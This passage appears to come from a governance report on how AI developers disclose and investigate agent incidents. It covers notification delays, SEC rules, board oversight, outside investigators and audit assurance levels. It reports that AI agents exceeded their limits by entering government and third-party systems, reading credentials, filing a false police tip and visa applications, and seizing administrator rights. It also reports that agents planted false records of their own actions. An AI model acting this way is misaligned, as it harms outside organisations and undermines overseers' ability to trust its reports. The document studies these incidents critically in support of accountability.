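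## Telling those affected, investors and the public

Reporting laws set deadlines for telling governments about incidents, but the owner of a computer that an AI agent has entered often needs to know sooner, because it has to change passwords, save its logs and perhaps warn its own customers. Notifying a particular affected party or authority is different from public disclosure, which means publishing an account that anyone can read. A developer can do either without the other. Anthropic, for example, has notified organisations that it has never publicly named.

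### Three intervals

The time between an incident and its publication has three parts:

- **Detection delay** runs from the agent's first unauthorised action until someone at the developer has evidence of it.
- **Notification delay** runs from that moment until the developer tells the affected party.
- **Publication delay** runs from notification until an account appears in public.

A long detection delay usually points to poor monitoring. A long notification delay means people who knew about the incident kept it to themselves or couldn't agree on what to say. A long publication delay more often has a good reason, such as a flaw the affected party hasn't fixed yet. Hoefer makes a similar distinction and finds at least three different clocks in one of Anthropic's cases.

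The detection date needs the most care because the developer normally supplies it. A company can make itself look prompt by counting from the day it confirmed an incident rather than the day someone first suspected it. Casar's question to Anthropic about traffic before 23 July is relevant to this date.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, a government agency, publishes Medicare statistics on a website. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had trouble getting the figures, and on 18 June it went beyond the public part of the site and accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached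 patient records, which Australian officials say are on separate systems.

OpenAI found the intrusion in mid-August, when the Hugging Face attack led it to review earlier training and tests. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. If OpenAI found the intrusion on 15 August, it took 58 days to detect it and another 26 to notify the government. Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that the notice went to a general email address, which Fischer and Presta describe as an inbox for the general public.

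Australians heard about the breach from their prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who announced it on 23 September while in New York for the UN General Assembly. OpenAI published its account five days later. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the access and for the company's response. OpenAI's review had also found unauthorised activity at three other Australian bodies, which deal with crime statistics, health and welfare. On 6 October Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Sam Altman did not attend, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

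Poor monitoring explains the 58 days. Newsroom America, citing the *New York Times*, reports that OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that nobody was properly monitoring models in training. The 26 days are harder to excuse. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI has admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. While OpenAI waited, Services Australia had no reason to change the credentials that the model had read.

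OpenAI called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". That description fits the intruder, but companies have warned one another about ordinary intrusions for decades, and they don't normally do it through a public inbox. The Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that later helped with the forensic investigation, takes reports of cyber incidents by telephone at any hour. An email to a general address can sit unread for days, so a company measuring its notification delay should count until someone responsible for the affected system replies. OpenAI's conduct improved once the case was public. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying the company had been very constructive and open since then.

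### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Late in the evening of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police website, asked the public for information about an unsolved homicide. The model filled in the page's form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but its instructions didn't rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

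Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after its AI model submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Company and police representatives met the next day, and both sides published accounts on 9 October. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the police call the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was 81 days, and Anthropic itself didn't know about the tip for the first 72.

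Faster notification could therefore have saved little more than a week, while better monitoring might have saved more than two months. Anthropic had begun reviewing old transcripts in July, but it started with its hacking tests and reached ordinary web tasks only later. Starting with the most dangerous tests was sensible, but it meant that a false lead in a murder case was reviewed later because it involved no hacking.

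The nine days mattered more than the outcome suggests. No detective saw the tip because the police website's filter had marked it as spam, but Anthropic's transcripts showed only that the model had submitted the form. As far as the company knew on 28 September, investigators might have been looking for a man who didn't exist.

### The visa applications

Anthropic also faced embarrassment that week over 20 incomplete visa applications that one of its models had filed on the State Department's live website. The department processed none of them.

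Accounts conflict on when the model filed the visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), which attributes its dates to a State Department official, says it filed 19 in August 2025 and one more in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* says it filed one in May 2026 and the other 19 that August. According to the White House, the incidents Anthropic reported in the week of 8 October were discovered in late September. The company therefore took either about 13 months or about six weeks to detect the batch of 19, which makes a great difference to how its monitoring should be judged. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October, one to two weeks after discovery, and published its report the next day.

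Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the State Department or the police. Anthropic says it withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Press accounts such as Hoefer's made the link between the practice form in the report and the visa applications. The number 20 comes from the State Department.

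An affected party can reasonably ask for anonymity, but anonymity prevents readers from checking Anthropic's statement that these cases had "minimal real-world impact". The names came out anyway, because the State Department, the Philadelphia police, the Australian prime minister and Hugging Face each confirmed or announced their own case. A developer that plans to delay disclosing an incident should assume that the affected party can disclose it at any time.

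Anthropic told the police, the State Department and the White House on three successive days, and published its report on the third. This suggests but doesn't prove that the company timed its notifications to fit the report. Such timing is natural for a press launch, but it means the affected party isn't told until the report is ready, even though it doesn't need the report.

### How the cases compare

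| Case | Detection delay | Notification delay | Publication delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | About 58 days | About 26 days | 13 days to the prime minister's statement, 18 to OpenAI's |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days |
| Visa applications (batch of 19) | About 6 weeks or 13 months | 1 to 2 weeks | 1 day |
| Anthropic's first three intrusions | Up to about 3 months | 3 days until it began contacting the organisations | 3 days |
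| Hugging Face | 9 days | About a day or less | About a day |

The row for Hugging Face counts from 11 July, when the agents began running commands there, to 20 July, when OpenAI found the stolen passwords. OpenAI's figures look excellent, but Hugging Face had already published its own account by then, so OpenAI had little left to withhold.

The length of Google's delay in telling the public about Gemini's break-ins depends on where the count starts. TechRadar puts it at roughly four months, counting from May, when the break-ins happened during an outside lab's test. Fischer and Presta put it at nearly two months, which fits a count from when Google learned of them. Both counts end in September, when Google confirmed the break-ins. The shorter figure better measures Google's willingness to publish, while the longer one is more useful to an outsider judging the whole system, including the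 lab that ran the test.

### Manifold Security's ledger

Manifold Security, which sells security products for AI, has compiled the broadest set of figures on these delays. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes Manifold's ledger of publicly reported incidents in which an agent took harmful actions that its operator hadn't intended. On 30 October the ledger contained 59 incidents, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. They range from sandbox escapes to attacks on software supply chains.

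The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of the incidents (about 14) and gave the exact model and version in 12% (about seven). They omitted or only partly disclosed 92% of the core details of the agents' setup, such as system prompts and reasoning settings.

The 70 days combine all three delays, so the figure can't show whether companies were slow to notice incidents or slow to disclose them. Anthropic knew about the false police tip for 11 of the 83 days between its submission and publication. The ledger also leaves out the slowest cases, because it includes only incidents that became public. An incident from September 2026 could appear in the October ledger only if somebody disclosed it within about two months. The true median is therefore probably longer than 70 days, although a few large reviews of old logs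 may have added many slow cases and raised the figure.

Manifold has a commercial interest in making disclosure look poor. This matters more when it judges what counts as a "core detail" or a full root cause than when it counts the days between public events, which anyone can check. A system prompt, for example, may be of great interest to researchers but of no use to Services Australia.

### What existing guidance asks for

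Practices 8 to 10 of the federal Key Practices deal with reporting. Under practice 8, a developer notifies affected parties. Under practice 9, it makes any legally required reports to authorities and voluntarily sends NIST and the NSA information on control incidents and near misses. Under practice 10, it shares details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", in the words of The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The guidance also recommends publishing the measures taken and any lessons that would help other developers.

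This order is sound because it puts the people with the most urgent need first. But "feasible" and "appropriate" leave almost everything to the developer's judgment, and OpenAI could have argued in August that nothing was feasible until its investigation ended. Trump administration officials were more direct, saying on 9 October that they now required developers to notify affected parties, though without any stated penalty, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

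Computer security has an older custom called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a flaw in a product tells its maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero research team usually allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Published flaws usually receive a shared reference number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Jack Nelson, the head of security at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that CVE disclosures are an imperfect but decent model for incidents involving agents. He would often contact the people using the software before telling the public.

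This custom supports only a delay in publication, though developers might cite it to defend a long silence. The researcher tells the maker about the flaw at the start, and the 90 days run from that notice. Secrecy protects users while the maker fixes the flaw. When an agent has already broken into a system, not telling the system's owner protects only the developer. The seven-day rule is also the closer comparison, because the agent has shown that the flaw can be exploited.

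TechRadar's writer complains that the Key Practices address organisations that train or evaluate agents, although about half of the incidents he counted affected outsiders who did neither. But guidance has to address someone, and only the developer can carry out practice 8. More practically, he says companies typically keep logs for 90 days, so the evidence can be gone before victims receive notice. The government heard about the Medicare breach on day 84. If Services Australia kept logs for the usual 90 days, it would have had six days to save the earliest records.

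The Key Practices also tell a developer to cancel the stolen credentials it controls. The victim has to cancel its own credentials, which it can't do until it knows about the theft.

### Early or complete?

The case for waiting is stronger than the Australian affair suggests. First reports are often wrong. They may identify the wrong developer's agent or the wrong website, and corrections rarely get as much attention as the original claim. A vague warning can lead a small organisation to waste a week of work. Publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw invites other attackers to use it. Hal Lonas, the technology chief of the identity-checking company Trulioo, called 70 days far too long in an interview with IT Brew, but accepted that a company needs time to get its "ducks in a row" and that the right delay depends on the type of incident.

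Anthropic's experience in the summer shows that a quick disclosure can be incomplete. The company wanted to disclose quickly, so it had an AI agent search the transcripts in its July review. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that this search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff found that set and in it a fourth intrusion, which dated from January. The company's announcement of 30 July had therefore been incomplete, and one organisation had been unaware of a break-in for months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further intrusions of similar severity.

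Even so, Anthropic was right to disclose the first three incidents before it published the result of the larger search on 9 September. If it had held back all notifications until then, the three organisations it began contacting on 27 July would have waited another 44 days. The delay would not have helped the fourth, because its case would still have come to light only in August. Anthropic later had to correct the public count from three incidents to four, which seems a small drawback.

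The argument for speed mostly concerns the affected party, who can start changing passwords with just two facts and a telephone number. Much of the argument for completeness concerns publication, because readers deciding whether to trust a developer need to know the root cause and can wait for it.

### A staged notice

A company can therefore give different people different amounts of information at different times. The schedule below is a hypothetical example and doesn't come from any developer or agency.

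| Stage | Deadline | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 24 hours after staff have evidence | The affected party's security team | What the agent touched and when, whether it has stopped, what to do now |
| Technical notice | 3 days after the first call | The same team | Times, network addresses, files, credentials and extracts from the logs |
| Short public statement | 14 days after the first call | Everyone | The type of incident, the number of affected parties, whether it is over; names only with consent |
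| Full account | 60 days after the first call | Everyone | Root cause, exact model, repairs, and corrections to earlier statements |

In the Medicare case, the first call might have gone like this:

> An AI agent that OpenAI was training entered your statistics portal on 18 June without permission. It read internal files and credentials. We found this yesterday, and the agent is no longer running. Please save your access logs from 17 June onwards and change every password stored on that server. We don't yet know whether it copied anything else. You can check who I am by ringing the security number on our website.

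If OpenAI had made that call on 16 August, Services Australia would have had 31 days, instead of six, before a 90-day limit on its logs expired. The short public statement would have followed by 30 August, more than three weeks before Albanese spoke. OpenAI's full account, which it published on 28 September, would not have been due until 15 October. The company could have told the government 25 days sooner without shortening its investigation.

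The last sentence of the call is needed because a stranger who phones a company and asks it to change its passwords sounds like a fraudster. Developers can reduce this problem by making contacts before they need them. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* reports that the FBI's new cybercrime strategy emphasises such relationships and aims to cut the time between detecting a threat and warning its partners from days to hours, and from hours to minutes. A developer can't know in advance whom its agents will reach, but it can keep a list of the national agencies that take such reports in the countries where its agents are likely to browse.

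Too many warnings would make the scheme useless. The first stage of Anthropic's large search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer examination, about 2% of the total, and almost all of them turned out to be harmless or minor. The 24 hours should therefore begin when a person has looked at the record and has reason to think that an agent acted on an outsider's system without permission, even if that person doesn't know why it happened or whether it did any damage. For minor cases, such as an agent that got around a fee for public data, a written notice within a week would be enough.

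The 14-day statement will also sometimes be too early, since a small organisation may need longer to repair its website. The developer can then publish the statement without the type of flaw. If even that would identify the victim, waiting is justified, but someone should have to renew the decision every few weeks so that the delay doesn't become permanent.

### What investors must be told

A listed developer may also have to tell investors about an incident. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, requires listed companies to report a material cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K, the form for events that must be reported before the next quarterly report. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, and it must make that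 decision "without unreasonable delay".

The rule's definition of an incident determines whether it covers harm that a company's model does to others. An incident must be an unauthorised occurrence on or conducted through the company's information systems, and it must jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. A break-in by an agent to an outsider's computers from the developer's machines fits the first requirement well, but it meets the second only if the developer's systems or information are also at risk.

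The visa applications and the police tip therefore fall outside the rule, and the Medicare breach probably does too. The Hugging Face attack is less clear, because OpenAI's agents also took over one of OpenAI's own machines and obtained credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI was privately held at the time, so the question didn't arise. If it had been listed, its lawyers would have had to consider whether the damage inside OpenAI was material. They could have ignored the harm to Hugging Face except where it affected OpenAI's costs, reputation or business.

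The rule also covers systems that a company uses but doesn't own, so a developer might have to file if thieves took its unreleased model from an evaluator's network. A listed company whose systems an agent has entered may also have to file an 8-K, but it can't do so until someone tells it about the intrusion. A developer that delays telling it can therefore keep that company's shareholders uninformed too.

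Outside this rule, American law doesn't require companies to announce every important event at once, but what they do say must not mislead. In March 2018, Alphabet discovered a flaw in its social network Google+. Its next quarterly reports didn't mention the flaw and told investors that there had been no material changes to the company's risks. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue, partly because a warning that something could happen can mislead if it has already happened. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

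### How Anthropic's filing describes the risk

Anthropic's S-1, published on 26 October, contains warnings of this type. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the filing warns that models could act against a user's original intent, for example by gaining access to third-party systems, and that the consequences could become more severe as models gain autonomy. Before the filing was published, Anthropic's models had already gained such access in at least four hacking tests. Anthropic ran less risk than Alphabet of misleading anyone, because it had published reports on these incidents in July and September, which investors could read before buying shares. Any developer that intends to raise money can reduce this risk by publishing incident reports early.

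The filing also says that people could sue Anthropic over harm its models cause, and that the company may be unable to insure itself adequately. It says a catastrophic incident would probably be too large for any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, to cover.

The length of these warnings attracted much of the attention. Wang and Soni of Reuters counted roughly 80 pages of risks in the 261-page main body of an earlier version of the prospectus, against 48 pages describing the business. SpaceX's prospectus had about 38 pages of risks in 277. The version Reuters saw acknowledges that models may recognise when somebody is testing them, which limits what the tests can show, and that unexpected abilities may come to light only after a release has led to "significant safety incidents".

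That is unusually frank for a prospectus. But a general warning gives investors very little information about how well the company contains its tests, and a small table would be more useful to them than a page about human extinction. Anthropic could publish the number of times each quarter that its agents acted on outsiders' systems, with the median delays in detection and notification, so that investors could see whether matters were improving. No rule requires such a table, and a company that was the only one to publish it might look worse than competitors that kept no count.

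### What the board should decide

Directors shouldn't draft notices or approve each one. Waiting for a board meeting before calling Services Australia would add days of delay. Staff should be free to notify an affected party without permission unless the notice will be late. The safety committee's chair is a suitable person to approve a delay, because executives and their lawyers have the most to lose from an embarrassing disclosure.

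If OpenAI had worked this way in August, whoever wanted to finish the investigation first would have had to justify the delay to the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He could have asked whether the credentials the model had read still worked. It's hard to see how anyone could have answered that without calling Canberra.

The board should set time limits for disclosure in advance and decide which reasons justify an extension. A request from the police or the affected party is a good reason, but an unfinished internal report or a product launch is not. For the most serious incidents, the committee should also see the public account before the company publishes it, along with the findings of someone outside the testing team who has checked it against the logs. Directors are poorly placed to improve the technical description, but they can ask what the company left out and who asked to leave it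 out.

Securities disclosure needs a separate decision. A group of senior finance and legal staff usually considers it first, and serious cases go to the audit committee. Someone from the security team has to take part, since accountants can't judge whether an incident is material if they hear only that a test "went out of scope". Until the news is public, the company should also stop directors and employees who know of a potentially material incident from trading its shares.

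Every quarter, the company should tell the directors how long it took to inform those affected, investors and the public of each incident that affected someone outside the company. It should include the dates when it first suspected and later confirmed each incident. The same page should list the affected parties the company has not yet been able to reach.

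## Outside investigations and audits

A board that doubts the company's account of an incident can ask outsiders to check it. But developers and journalists use "independent review" for several quite different arrangements, so directors who ask for one may not get the kind they wanted.

- An **incident investigation** establishes what happened in one event and why.
- A **model test** measures what one model can do or how it tends to behave, usually before release.
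- An **audit** checks a company's practices against its own promises and an outside standard, and repeats the check at intervals.
- An **embedded evaluator** works inside the developer with access close to an employee's, and can watch decisions as staff make them.

| Review | Who pays | Who sets the scope | What reviewers can see | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident investigation (METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI) | METR's donors; OpenAI supplied free use of its models | OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions with the investigators | Transcripts, the agents' messages, some staff | OpenAI in full; the public with redactions |
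| Model test | The developer, or the tester's donors | The developer and the tester, by agreement | Mostly the model's behaviour | The developer; sometimes the public, in summary |
| Audit (largely a proposal so far) | Usually the company under audit | A published standard, which the auditor can go beyond | Internal records, systems and staff | The board and executives in full; the public in summary |
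| Embedded evaluator (Anthropic's programme) | Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture; METR uses its own money | The evaluator, within limits Anthropic sets | Much of what an employee can see | Anthropic; the public, subject to redactions or Anthropic's approval |

Even an excellent test of a model can miss a containment failure. In June, an outside tester could have measured GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability accurately without noticing that OpenAI's agents were misusing the package service, because the tester would have been looking only at the model.

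Outside audits of a whole developer barely exist yet, and the nearest examples each cover a single control. METR lists an exercise, published on 22 October, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A director could ask which of these OpenAI has since fixed.

METR takes no fees from developers. Donations fund it, but it accepts access and tokens (free use of the models) from the companies it assesses, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It used about $400,000 worth of tokens in the Hugging Face investigation. Tokens can't pay salaries, so they probably give developers less influence than a fee would, but METR could not have done the investigation without the tokens.

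### How METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack

Two METR employees and one from Redwood agreed on terms with OpenAI on 29 July, ten days after the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. They would answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and had some interest in the answer, since fixing a test is easier than correcting a model's behavior. The question was still fair, and Wijk and colleagues found that the test's impossible tasks had contributed.

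OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. For that visit and another in early August, they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in their draft that the set was incomplete, so OpenAI invited them back in mid-August and gave them a broader set. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the main message board, and they had spoken with nine OpenAI researchers.

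The extra time let the investigators correct at least one mistake. They had thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the others' work. A report written after two days could easily have misdescribed how the agents organised themselves.

Six days was still short for a thorough investigation, which METR had acknowledged in July could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. METR had said that investigators would need to trace the behaviour back to the training that produced it and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The agreement with OpenAI excluded both tasks, along with the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own machines, the extent of the security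 breach, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the quality of OpenAI's internal inquiry.

A director deciding whether hacking tests could resume would have needed answers on most of the excluded subjects. The investigation is good evidence about what the agents did to Hugging Face and why, but it does not show whether OpenAI's repairs worked. The investigators also did not check OpenAI's own technical report, which they had not seen before publication. The two reports came out on the same day, so a reader could easily take one as confirmation of the other.

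Even on the seven questions, the investigators qualified several conclusions:

- They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. They concluded that all or nearly all of the attacking agents ran on two models, but couldn't rule out a few others.
- At least 96 transcripts contained false records that agents had planted about their own actions. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious trial, but they couldn't exclude subtler ones.
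- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but couldn't be certain.
- They could not run the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Their account of its motives therefore depends on what it wrote at the time.

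Most transcripts were also very long, often many millions of tokens. If a typical one had three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to finish it and more than a century of working time to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack.

The analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and in one case the summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. The investigators found no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but wrote that they were "not confident we would have detected it". Using a competitor's model as a second reader would help, but OpenAI would be reluctant to share its models' raw reasoning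 with a competitor. Giving people more time to check samples would be more realistic.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the engagement. It limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private report, and removed some detail about how the research model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues say that the report notes any other removal important to their conclusions.

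They also disclose, as few auditors would, that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some judgement calls in the drafting. A ban on fees therefore has limits, because an investigator who depends on the next invitation still has a reason to soften criticism.

### The investigation of Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic offered METR broader terms for investigating Anthropic's own intrusions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes an initial eight-week agreement that the two sides can extend. METR would see transcripts from outside the incident period, which could show whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. It could also speak to employees, and Anthropic would allow them to share confidential information.

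The investigation was useful before it produced any findings, since Anthropic's staff discovered the fourth intrusion while collecting material for METR. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended on 4 November. METR's list of publications included no report on the incidents as of 23 November, but this is weak evidence of a delay because the list also omits the Hugging Face report. On 5 November, METR published a large study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this study was separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

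Anthropic's directors should know whether the investigation is still running, has finished, or is waiting for the company to approve redactions. A contract can help by setting a deadline for the investigators to report to the board, even if the public version comes later.

### Embedded evaluators

Investigations start after something has gone wrong, but on 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that all frontier developers also give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, assess its models' behaviour and report incidents, according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days and promised assessors "editorial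 independence".

The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, in the negotiations that followed. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

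The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion was to have the developer's employees observe the evaluators at work, which would make it harder for staff to speak freely. Another would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would tie up scarce evaluators and keep them from comparing companies. The fear is reasonable, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

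By 15 October Anthropic and METR had agreed on terms much closer to Amodei's promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Excluding privileged material could matter a great deal after an incident, because companies often run internal inquiries through lawyers.

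Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can dispute in public.
3. Evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights to those in the second tier. METR was the only one in October.

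Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR has similar access but lacks the inspectors' authority, because it is there at Anthropic's invitation. Bank inspectors work for the government and can demand records by law, and the bank can't choose different ones.

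METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how such redaction rights can work in practice, although it began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions, and it listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

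Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible reason to keep the details from the public, but not from Anthropic's directors, who already have a duty to protect the company's secrets.

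METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. When management and an outside evaluator disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, the disagreement should go straight to a safety committee.

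In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. This criticism is better evidence of independence than any contract term. The terms also vary a good deal between reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, they had seen only the company's internal report, so they could judge its argument but not the facts behind it.

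### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each. By comparison, METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months.

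Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation. The two companies also have an older commercial partnership, under which, according to Anthropic, they invest together in a centre inside Accenture that designs products using Claude for business customers. If Faculty's evaluators found that a Claude model regularly ignored limits on what it could access, publishing that finding could reduce their colleagues' sales and upset a client that pays for both kinds of work. Even if nobody suppressed the report, this pressure could lead evaluators to soften a finding they were unsure about.

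Accounting firms faced the same conflict of interest. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but no such rule applies to AI evaluators.

Anthropic argues that Accenture knows how businesses use AI, and that evaluators make Anthropic's accountability easier to verify without reducing it. The arrangement isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can add evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic eventually wants the state or pooled funds to pay for the evaluation, which would end its direct payments to Accenture. Accenture would still earn money from Claude, so pooled funding would remove only part of the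 conflict of interest.

Accenture's weaker publication rights may matter more for now than its commercial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate, and CNA reports that Anthropic's other partners have less access and weaker publication rights than METR. A board should therefore give little weight to a lack of published criticism from Faculty. It could ask for Faculty's unedited findings and for the total that Anthropic and Accenture pay each other each year. Until the conflict of interest is gone, METR or another evaluator without a commercial stake should do the reviews that decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

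### Levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), that a board could use to judge how much an audit proves. The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level. In an audit, as they define it, an outside party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously checks a developer's systems and practices and its claims about safety and security. They say the audit should cover the whole organisation, including models that only staff use.

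| Level | Feasibility in January 2026 | What a board could conclude | What it could not conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice; the proposed minimum for frontier AI | A particular system has the properties the auditor checked, if the company's information is right | That the company's information is right, or that its other systems are safe |
| AAL-2 | The proposed near-term goal for leading developers | Auditors have compared more of the company's claims with internal evidence and looked at risks across the company | That nobody misled the auditors |
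| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Auditors have examined the company broadly and relied on few untested assumptions | That a determined deception would have failed |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | The company has not deceived the auditors about anything significant | That the next model or environment will be safe |

In the Irregular case, an AAL-1 auditor might well have accepted the companies' mistaken belief that the test machines were offline. An AAL-2 auditor would have been more likely to check, but only if the audit covered a vendor's machines. AAL-4 would have added little, because nobody was lying. The scale mainly measures how well an audit guards against dishonest or incomplete information, while the failures of 2026 came mostly from honest mistakes. A board worried about containment can learn at least as much from the list of what the auditors physically tested as from the level.

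An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include a list of the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when any of them stops being true. This works only if someone tells the auditor that an assumption has failed. They also propose periodic reviews of slow-changing matters, such as governance, automated monitoring of fast-changing ones, and a new review after a serious incident.

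The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already do this kind of work and would probably gain from more demand for it. The contributors also recommend rules that would constrain these organisations. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that supervises American accounting firms, could withdraw a poor auditor's accreditation.

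### State law

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to use any, so a developer can comply by stating that it used none.

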